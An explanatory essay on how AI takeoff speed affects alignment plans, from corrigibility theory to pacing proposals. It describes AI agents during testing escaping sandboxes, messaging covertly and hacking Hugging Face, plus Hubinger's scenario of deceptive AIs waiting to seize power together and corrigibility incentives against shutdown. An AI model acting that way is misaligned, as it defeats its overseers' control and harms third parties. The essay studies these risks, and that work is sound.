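In the fast continuous takeoff, delegation survives for experimental work, and the other proposals probably couldn't keep up without it. The laboratory would need AI to speed up more than four-fifths of its alignment research, and it would need enough computing power for that research. It would also need to know that its first AI researchers weren't scheming. Small steps between generations help with this, because AIs that people have already examined can review the work of slightly stronger ones. But if the sweet spot covered three generations, it would last only 15 weeks, and people would have to rely on any new theory of alignment when they had barely begun to evaluate it.

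Carlsmith therefore thinks delegation reduces the need for restraint but doesn't replace it. Rushing through automated alignment research during an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous even if the AIs were good at it. As OpenAI wrote in September, "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace" with capabilities. If the conceptual work turns out to be necessary, a laboratory that kept releasing a model every five weeks would be trusting arguments that no human had had time to understand.

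Delegating alignment research to AI systems doesn't work in a discontinuous takeoff. The AIs available before the jump might already be excellent researchers, and a company that kept them at that level for a year could learn a great deal. But the AIs would have no intermediate systems to experiment on, so they could study the new model before it existed only through conceptual research, which is the hardest kind for people to check. After the jump, the new model would be the system best able to study itself.

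## Do mathematical and proof-based proposals depend on takeoff?

Mathematical and proof-based proposals depend less on how takeoff goes than on how much time researchers have before it starts. A finished proposal might still work after a large jump in capability, when testing and oversight probably would not. But nobody has finished one, and its guarantee would cover only AI that developers built the way the proposal requires.

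Mathematical and proof-based proposals appeal most to people who worry that alignment must work on the first critical try. Engineers who test and fix a model need rounds of correction, and perhaps warning shots, because they learn from its failures, whereas a theorem about a design holds before anyone builds it. But this research has already taken many years and could take many more.

### Agent foundations

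Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents, including what it means for one to have a goal, reason about itself or accept correction. Any guarantee it produced would come from a theorem about every system that fits a definition, so the guarantee would hold whether developers reached such a system in one step or many.

Work on getting AIs to accept correction shows how slow this can be. An AI that is trying to finish a task has a reason to stop people from switching it off. If its designers reward it for being switched off, it has a reason to misbehave until someone does so. In 2015 Soares and colleagues described the problem of designing an AI with neither incentive, as part of a broader idea called corrigibility.

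Researchers still disagree about exactly what to prove. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks only that an AI shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, and that it not try to prevent or cause the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) recounts that Soares and colleagues also wanted the AI to be honest and to repair broken safety measures. The 2026 paper drops Thornley's ban on causing the press, because an AI whose actions would lead to a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to shut it down.

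*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem. One alternative is to make the AI unsure what people want, so that it treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it is doing something wrong. This fails if the AI becomes overconfident or misjudges how rational people are. Thornley instead proposes an AI with gaps in its preferences. It would prefer good work to bad work over the same period, but would have no preference between a longer period and a shorter one, so it would have no reason to fight for more time. Even if this works in theory, developers would still have to train a neural network that fits the definition and show that it does.

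### Why MIRI moved away from technical research

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013 and moved to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. At the end of 2020, Soares judged that the newer work had "largely failed". MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

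MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Politicians and the public had also taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Bourgon still considered policy work "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other known plan was even less likely to succeed.

The decision is better evidence about timelines than about takeoff speed. When MIRI polled its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast put AGI nine years away. If nine years seemed too short for the theory, a takeoff of five years instead of one would not have helped much. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called for governments to halt frontier development "for a very long time", which would also give theorists the time they lack.

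One MIRI employee dissented, arguing that research was still the organisation's comparative advantage and that its experience with agent foundations could inform safety standards. MIRI nevertheless closed its agent foundations team that summer (abramdemski, 2024, *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*). Others have continued the work, but in late 2026 they are still proposing definitions and conjectures rather than a design that a laboratory could use.

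### ARC's search for explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) starts from real neural networks and tries to explain why they behave as they do. Christiano returned to lead it in 2026 and set out the plan in *Returning to ARC*.

At present, developers can find out how often a model solves a certain kind of maths problem only by running it. ARC wants to predict that rate by explaining how the model's internal workings produce it. If such an explanation showed that a model told the truth only because it believed it was in training, developers could predict that it would lie later, and could change the training to prevent this.

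Such a method might find faults that testing would miss. If a model would attempt a takeover in one conversation out of a billion, a million test conversations have only about a 0.1% chance of including an attempt. An explanation of the model's behaviour could reveal the danger even if no attempt occurred during testing.

ARC is betting that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. It is also betting that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, to which Christiano gives less than even odds. Training already finds complicated behaviours automatically, so a similar search might find the explanations too.

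An ARC researcher wrote that the organization had made faster theoretical progress in 2025 than at any time since 2022. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6–12 months.

He sees ARC's work as a backup in case existing alignment and control methods break down before broadly superhuman AI, which he considers 20–30% likely. If they do, slowing AI development would probably give researchers months or years, most of them chaotic, so he wants them to do as much of the thinking as possible beforehand.

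### Guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI is an approach adapted from engineering. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines it by three components: a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that guarantees that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a probability bound instead of a certainty.

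For an AI that runs a power grid, the world model would describe the generators, lines and demand. The specification might allow at most a one-in-a-million chance of a blackout per year. The AI would have to supply a certificate, a mathematical object showing that its way of running the grid stays within that limit. Certificates are hard to find but easy to check, so a small, trusted program can check them however intelligent the AI is. This proposal therefore seems not to depend on step size.

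The world model is much harder to build for the whole world than for a grid. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says such models are still hard to construct, and that some skills are hard to turn into verifiable code. For example, a physicist can write a program to steer a rocket but can't write down how they recognise their own mother.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. ARIA hoped to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), its director explained that it had cancelled its plan to develop specialised machine learning because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably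 soon have the necessary abilities anyway.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely. The programme now builds general tools for AI-written proofs and applies them first to cybersecurity. A good precedent is seL4, a formally verified operating-system core that held up when expert testers attacked real systems that used it, including a helicopter. Rapid AI progress has therefore made the tools more useful while making the original plan for controlling powerful AI less realistic.

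### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is a system that predicts but has no goals. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), argues that an AI is dangerous as an agent only if it combines intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. Scientist AI is meant to have intelligence, but no goals and few ways to act.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers would train such a predictor. They would first label nearly all text as something a person said, which leaves open whether it is true. The AI could then learn that people say they want to survive, without coming to want survival itself. Developers would train it to estimate how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed set of data, and would never reward it for what happens after it answers. Otherwise, training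 might favour an AI that causes a bank run by predicting one.

Before releasing an answer, a separate guardrail program would use the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the probability of a specified harm. It would withhold the answer if the increase was too large.

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, one that underestimates harm in just the right places. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

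chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

At each level of error, some share of the possible predictors are dangerous before training. R is the largest of these shares, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

The authors expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. But the theorem doesn't assume independence, and a single hidden goal could cause all the mistakes at once. The argument therefore relies on C staying small, which the authors expect because nothing in training rewards such a goal. They acknowledge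 that nobody can directly calculate either number. Experiments could show that R is too large, but they couldn't by themselves certify that it is small.

The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, began in 2025 with $40 million and plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The interviewer Rob Wiblin reports that critics fear Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter, because frontier AI is advancing so fast and costs so much to match.

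### What cheap proofs change

Until recently, the effort of writing proofs was a good reason to doubt all these proposals. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) describes researchers' fascination and unease now that AI has proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, and solved other problems of similar stature.

Alignment theorists are already using this ability. Resolution, an AI safety startup where Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist, had AI agents write a computer-checked proof of a known result that it needs for studying how neural networks generalise. A researcher and AI agents first wrote a 112-page plan that closely followed the literature, and agents then carried it out. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reports that the work took about a week and an estimated $135,000 of AI use, and produced about 600,000 lines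 of proof.

In each case, however, people already knew exactly what they wanted to prove. A mathematical statement can be short even when its proof is very long. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Nobody has a similarly short and exact mathematical statement of "this AI will not cause a catastrophe".

A system can provably obey a plausible safety rule and still cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent. Suppose a guardrail withholds any answer that would raise the odds of a catastrophe by more than 1% of their current value, and the initial odds are one in a million. A company proves that its system always obeys this rule. If each answer raises the odds by the full 1%, the chance of catastrophe reaches about 2% after 1,000 answers and 75% after 1,500. The proof is correct, but the rule doesn't limit the combined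 effect of many answers. Bengio and colleagues recognise this gap and suggest a risk budget for the whole series. That fix is easy once somebody notices the problem, but checking the proof would not reveal it.

Bengio and colleagues also leave people to choose which harm to prevent. They say that specifying that harm well enough to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve alignment by itself, though they think an imperfect choice is good enough for a guardrail. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will need to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions. These include choices about how much risk is acceptable and to whom, which no proof can settle.

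Faster proofs should still speed up the search for good definitions. A theorist who proposes a definition of corrigibility could have AI look for absurd consequences the same day, instead of spending months on it. But the overall gain may be modest. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates being about 50% more productive at mathematics, even though AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours. That is the same gain as making a third of the work instant. At that rate, a ten-year research programme would still take more than six and a half years, which is longer than the whole slow takeoff.

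### Would the guarantee cover the AI that matters?

A guarantee covers only the system it was proved for. Ammann notes that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system in front of them. A company that retrains its model may need a new proof. AI could perhaps produce one for every five-week model generation, so speed alone isn't a serious obstacle.

A jump in capability causes more trouble because a much more intelligent AI is more likely to find effects that the world model leaves out and the proof doesn't cover. ARIA's programme also relies on AI to write the proofs and help with the specifications. Ammann is watching whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, including after large advances or a change of paradigm. The proposal therefore depends partly on the same continuity as the laboratories' plans.

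Scientist AI depends on how large the jumps in capability are if people use it to guard a different AI. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses theorems to argue that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a system more powerful than the filter. The paper also raises the question of why anyone would use the untrusted system if the Scientist AI were equally capable. A guardrail could block everything it didn't understand, but after a large jump it might have to block most of what made the new AI useful.

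The other obstacle is that developers have to choose the design that has the guarantee. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that most such approaches either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from how leading models are normally trained. If a company training an ordinary model got an unexpected jump in capability, a theorem about Scientist AI would not protect anyone from that model. ARC's approach has an advantage here because it aims to explain the kind of network companies already build.

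### From a slow takeoff to a sudden jump

All four proposals survive the slow takeoff, in the sense that it makes none of them less useful. Five years is long enough for ARC to find out whether its bets are failing and for LawZero to improve on its first products. A complete theory of agents would probably still need much longer, unless AI also became good at finding the right definitions.

Verified software survives the fast continuous takeoff best. AI can write more proofs as it improves, and laboratories could use these proofs to secure the computers that hold and monitor their models. Proving that the models themselves are safe would be harder to do in time. ARIA gave its programme about three and a half years, and a one-year takeoff leaves little time to start anything similar. ARC's approach and Scientist AI would survive only if their main ideas already worked when takeoff began, so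 that AI only had to do the engineering.

In the discontinuous takeoff, only methods that are already finished can help. ARC's method, if it succeeded, would be especially valuable because developers could apply it to the new model during training. If ARC has a 10% chance of succeeding in time, and the company behind the jump has a 50% chance of using the method, then the method has about a 5% chance of helping. An early jump would lower that chance by leaving ARC less time.

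## Will early failures give warning, and will developers slow down in time?

AI failures gave warning in 2026, and developers tightened their safeguards in response. But developers have slowed down by only weeks so far, and proposals that rely on a slowdown need months or years.

Many plans count on a warning shot. A company may intend to carry on as usual and stop only if something goes badly wrong. For that to work, four things have to happen:

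1. A serious failure happens before the critical point.
2. Someone notices it.
3. The people who notice it understand what it means for more capable systems.
4. Developers or governments change what they do because of it.

If each link had an independent 80% chance of holding, all four would hold only 41% of the time. A jump in capability could break the first link, while a fast continuous takeoff would leave less time for the other three.

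### Could similar AIs fail without warning?

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, now a researcher at Anthropic, argued that people may get no warning of deceptive AI even if takeoff is gradual. He expected the advanced AIs at any given time to be very similar, because many would be copies of one model and developers would build new models by adapting old ones or copying each other's methods. If the first advanced AI were secretly misaligned, the others probably would be too, with similar goals.

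A lone deceptive AI might try to seize power before it was likely to succeed if it expected its developers to replace it with a model that had different goals. But if its replacement would share its goals, it could wait. All the deceptive AIs could then act together once they were likely to win, and the first visible failure would be irreversible. Hubinger concluded that developers would have to align the first advanced AI properly, because they couldn't count on correcting it later.

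One critic replied that similar algorithms need not lead to similar alignment, since developers fine-tune models on different data for different jobs. Hubinger thought fine-tuning mostly determines which task a capable model does and doesn't change its goals. The critic's more important objection was that the warning is lost because of a sudden jump in ability, not because the AIs are similar. In Hubinger's scenario, AIs as a group go from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a flawless joint betrayal. If their abilities improved gradually, some would try to deceive people while they were still bad at it, and people would catch them.

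Another participant in the debate described how even gradual progress could give no warning. A successful takeover requires enough power, the skill to deceive people, and the judgement to know when an attempt would work. If AIs become good at deception and judgement first, they won't try until they can win, even if all three abilities improve smoothly. The critic asked why nobody would catch such AIs deceiving people about smaller things.

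Discontinuity seems the greater threat to early warning because it removes chances to observe every kind of failure, whereas similarity mainly hides patient, coordinated attempts to seize power. Hubinger and the critic also disagreed partly about what counts as a warning. Hubinger meant accidents with real damage, like Chernobyl, while the critic included anything that could convince experts, such as deception discovered during training.

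### The incidents of 2026

The most serious incident began while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack with their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages. Together, they broke into Hugging Face in search of answers to the test and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of this.

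Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, after a setup error connected the tests to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

The first link held in all these cases, since people could still stop the models and investigate, but it may not hold for long. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) feared that within 6–12 months a similarly misaligned group of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

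The OpenAI incident was also a small test of Hubinger's argument, because most of the agents were copies of one model. They still behaved differently from one another. Some recognised the hacking as unethical and refused to join in. One hesitated because the plan seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Misbehaviour therefore spread from agent to agent, but it was also conspicuous, and on 4 July the agents' activity crashed one of OpenAI's internal services. However, these agents were trying to cheat on a test, not waiting for a chance to seize power, so the incident is little evidence that patient, deceptive AIs would be as easy to spot.

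### How long it took to notice

According to OpenAI, an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May. Later that month an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the board or realise how much the agents were communicating. Their team rebuilt the service, unintentionally wiping the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. That delay is just over a third of a model generation in the slow takeoff, but almost two generations in the fast continuous one.

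Hugging Face was quicker, ending the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. To analyse the attack, it first tried two of Anthropic's models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used a Chinese model with no such restriction. Safeguards against misuse can therefore slow down the people responding to a failure.

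Hugging Face did not learn whose agents were responsible until about ten days after the break-in. If OpenAI's timeline is right, it linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day, so most of the delay came from OpenAI not knowing rather than from secrecy.

Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI had given no date for them. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 36 days after the announcement and the same day as an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still left some things undisclosed. A generation in the fast continuous takeoff is slightly shorter than 36 days, so other developers would have been training the next model before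 they knew what had gone wrong with this one.

Companies may also have more warnings than they can sort through. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most caused no known harm, but the first message on OpenAI's board, a request for a missing file, would have looked harmless too.

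### One incident, several lessons

People who broadly agreed about what had happened drew different conclusions. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity specialist quoted by Tom's Hardware, considered it a containment failure. In OpenAI's first announcement (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said it proved that AI safety needs open collaboration and broad access to AI for defenders. Amodei took it as a reason to slow down. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

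There is good evidence that missing safeguards mattered. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. But containment is only part of the explanation, because OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. A company that fixed only its sandbox might go on training each new model to look for ways out. The incident is therefore a warning about more capable models as well as about OpenAI's security.

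### What the incidents changed

The clearest effects were at OpenAI, which locked away the model responsible for most of the activity and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest such run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also began requiring monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they used tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

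OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards both because of the incident and because of what its forthcoming Astra model could do. The pause didn't stop development for long, since both GPT-6 Astra and its successor were ready for outside testing by December.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The incident may have led some people to sign, but a letter with that many signatures was probably already being prepared, and it was about the speed of AI research.

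There is better evidence that the incident influenced Amodei's September call for a slowdown, because he named it as one of his two reasons. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and asked governments to require the same of other companies.

In November Anthropic went further. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei said that neither a safety or security incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the delay. The summer's incidents could still have influenced the delay indirectly, by changing his mind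 in September.

Governments have done less. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and with recommending outside evaluators across the industry. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported in early December that members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, but none was law. Most measures in one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would not start for 18 months, which is three generations in the slow takeoff and longer than the entire fast continuous takeoff.

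In February, before any of these incidents became public, Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause, so the decision can't have been a reaction to them. Dropping it still weakens the fourth link. A company that makes a binding commitment decides in advance what it will do if its safeguards fall behind. Otherwise, someone has to persuade its leaders again after each warning, when stopping may be very expensive.

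### What would a waiting period achieve?

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI improves without stopping it. Unlike most alignment proposals, which have to work in whatever takeoff happens, pacing would change the takeoff itself. People outside the AI laboratories could use the extra time too. For example, the economics blog Noahpinion mentions better security around biological laboratories.

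Amodei's main proposal is a legal waiting period. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's 14-day wait is a voluntary experiment with the same idea.

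By simple arithmetic, a 90-day wait in each generation looks very effective. In the fast continuous takeoff, ten generations of five weeks each take about a year. With 90 days added, each generation would last about four months, and all ten would take about three and a half years. Each generation would then have time for two of the two-month correction rounds from the earlier example.

But this assumes that research stops during the wait, which the proposal doesn't require. A company could keep doing research with the best model it was already allowed to use. If new models still arrived every five weeks, the AI doing the research would be only about two or three generations behind the newest one.

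*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). The 126-day delay is about a fifth of the 600 days that ten full waits would add. A 14-day wait would delay ASI by 37 days. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

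Delaying one training run achieves even less if research continues meanwhile. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial". In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The delay did let Anthropic move more than 100 people to safety work, and find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

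A waiting period would also give developers two or three months to examine each model before it could influence its successors, a benefit these estimates leave out. A model that intended to sabotage its successors would first have to pass that examination. Fourteen days is too short for even one correction round. In the discontinuous takeoff, a wait could prevent the new model from immediately building a still stronger one, but it would not make the new model itself safe, and that model might already be past the critical point.

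Some critics consider the approach far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei proposes slowing to about 85 km/h, when the only sensible choice is to stop the car.

### Three proposals for a longer stop

Christiano told Patel that AI companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion. Even if a company then saw its models going wrong, it would be under heavy pressure to continue. Christiano also doubts that companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough to notice such problems and respond properly. Mowshowitz describes the condition for resuming as much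 better alignment and much better security.

Carlsmith suggests that developers save a limited pause for the "sweet spot", when AI can help most with alignment but can't yet take control. But Christiano worries that without better security, nobody will be in a position to pause by then. If he is right, developers need to pause early to keep the option of pausing later.

The AI Futures Project wants a pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiations for an international slowdown. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, describes their preferred outcome, Plan A, in a fictional scenario. In 2029 the US and China agree not to race to superintelligence. All AI research becomes public, so every country can see what the others are doing, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The world also enters a state of "mutually assured compute destruction".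 Superintelligence arrives in 2040. If the ten steps of the reference scenarios were spread evenly over those 11 years, each would take about 13 months, more than twice as long as in the slow takeoff.

Larsen and colleagues present Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. They wrote it as a detailed story because they think most AI policies look much less convincing once someone tries to describe how they would succeed. One apparent weakness is that publishing all research would also teach its methods to anyone running a secret project, so the deal depends heavily on finding these projects.

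MIRI's call for an international halt to frontier development goes furthest. MIRI doesn't want to wait for a better warning because it expects that people won't survive the decisive failure.

| Proposal | Warning | Detection | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | None to start each wait, but an agency needs signs of danger to justify extending it | Evaluators must recognise a much stronger model and check that nobody uses it for research | Other leading companies must follow the same rule |
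| Christiano's pause | None beyond today's evidence, if companies accept it | Companies must be able to tell when security and alignment are good enough to resume | Competitors must pause too, or be far enough behind |
| Plan A | Enough alarm to bring the US and China to a deal | Inspectors must find secret AI projects | Both governments must keep the deal for years |
| MIRI's halt | Enough alarm to persuade governments before the critical point | Inspectors must be able to find forbidden AI development anywhere, for a very long time | Every country capable of frontier development must take part |

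A waiting period depends least on the four links because it applies automatically to every much stronger model. The more ambitious proposals could provide far more time, but only if governments first accept a warning and act on it, and the fourth link has been the weakest so far.

### The case against slowing down

Amodei used to share a common objection to slowing down, that nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He writes that studying alignment on the models of 2023 was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them, and that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock reply that his current proposals would not provide that much time.

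He still rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he also thinks more people would die during a delay. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People who support slowing down have to weigh such deaths against a lower risk of catastrophe.

The AI Futures Project agrees that the US can't pause alone for many years. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. The group therefore wants an international deal. If China refused one, the group would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. The two sides disagree about how much time alignment needs and how hard to try for a deal.

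A global agreement to slow or pause AI would be difficult to reach and enforce. Scientific American reports that Anthropic has suggested a mechanism for one, loosely modelled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The Council on Foreign Relations calls this an extremely complex form of arms control, since several leading laboratories in several countries would have to agree. A better algorithm is also much easier to hide from inspectors than a missile. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* notes that developers are easy to identify now because frontier AI needs so much computing power, but that this might not last. A halt could therefore become harder to enforce the longer it went on.

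A slowdown could also make a later jump more likely. The same essay warns that a ban on large training runs would let unused computing power build up. If available computing power tripled each year and developers used all of it after a two-year ban, the next run could be nine times as large as the last. DeepMind found a few sudden jumps on individual tasks, which came with increases of about tenfold or more. A badly designed pause could therefore turn a continuous takeoff into something closer to a discontinuous one. Governments could reduce this danger by gradually raising the limit on training runs or by restricting the supply of chips. A waiting period leaves less computing power unused, because companies can continue to train models.

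The essay argues for saving a pause until takeoff, when researchers can study much more capable systems. That was a good reason not to pause in 2023, but it is weaker now that forecasters such as Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

Finally, the danger may be smaller than supporters of a slowdown believe. Olson describes a warning about an intelligence explosion by a group including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist. The group admits that shortages of computing power, diminishing returns or long training runs could prevent one. Critics also accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect its own position (regulatory capture).

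These objections apply more strongly to a long halt than to a waiting period. If new models contribute little to AI research, keeping them out of it for 90 days barely sets a company back. The wait becomes a serious setback only when each new model greatly speeds up research, which is also when developers most need time to examine the model.

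## Which alignment plans does a slow takeoff break?

A slow takeoff breaks plans that depend on one developer having the most powerful AI to itself. It also gives companies and governments years to hand over work and decisions to AI, so people could lose influence even if every system does what its owner asks. Most alignment methods still benefit from a slow takeoff, mainly because it leaves time for more rounds of correction, but they only align the models of the developers who use them.

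### Plans that need a long lead

A pivotal act is a single decisive use of an aligned AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. In the usual example, the AI builds microscopic robots that melt the chips in every other AI project. The plan is appealing because alignment has to work only once, on one task, for one developer. But the developer's AI must be far more capable than any rival's, and the developer must act before rivals catch up.

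A milder plan relies on a careful developer staying ahead of careless ones and using its lead to test its models thoroughly. This idea is part of Anthropic's reason for refusing to pause unilaterally.

One way to judge how quickly rivals catch up is to compare the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general capabilities index.

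Open models lag further behind on some other measures. Barry puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking and related skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

| Measure | Lag | Model generations behind, slow takeoff | Model generations behind, fast continuous takeoff |
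|---|---|---|---|
| General index | 4 months | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months | 1.0–1.2 | 5–6 |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 1.3–1.7 | 7–9 |

Suppose the critical point comes after the sixth of the ten steps, and a rival stays four months behind the leader. In the slow takeoff, the leader passes that point after three years, and the rival passes it four months later, while the leader is still on its seventh step. At least two developers then have AI past that point for the remaining 20 months. In the fast continuous takeoff, the leader is already on its last step when the rival reaches the critical point.

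The leader loses this advantage if its rival speeds up too. A rival whose research also went five times as fast would close a four-month gap in about 24 days, so it would be less than one generation behind in either scenario. The real gap could be larger than these figures, because leading laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released, or smaller, because their closest rivals may be each other.

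A careful developer's lead also limits the total time it can hold back its models. If it is four months ahead, its delays can add up to four months before the rival catches up. Spread over ten generations, that is only about 12 extra days for each model.

Plans that need a single leader are most likely to work in a discontinuous takeoff, where one model could get far ahead of every rival. But developers are also least likely to know how to align the model in that scenario.

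### Could solving alignment still end in disaster?

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a 2024 essay by Seth Herd, argues that a slow takeoff could end in catastrophe even if alignment works. The argument has five steps:

1. If people solve alignment, the first AGIs will probably follow the orders of whoever controls them. People who run AI projects like power, and an AI that follows instructions seems easier to build than one that shares humanity's values.
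2. In a slow takeoff, a pivotal act would be difficult. The AI's owners would have to hack rival projects and then monitor everyone for new ones. This could fail or start a nuclear war, and they might not dare to try.
3. Without a pivotal act, more and more groups will get AGI that can improve itself.
4. The first group to attack will probably win. It could order its AGI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, and develop new weapons until it has one that works.
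5. Sooner or later somebody will give that order, and the result could be extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

The danger increases with the number of groups. Herd compares the situation to nuclear deterrence, which has held so far, but with only nine participants. Suppose each group has an independent 0.1% chance per year of ordering an attack. The chance of at least one attack in ten years is then about 9% with nine groups and 86% with 200.

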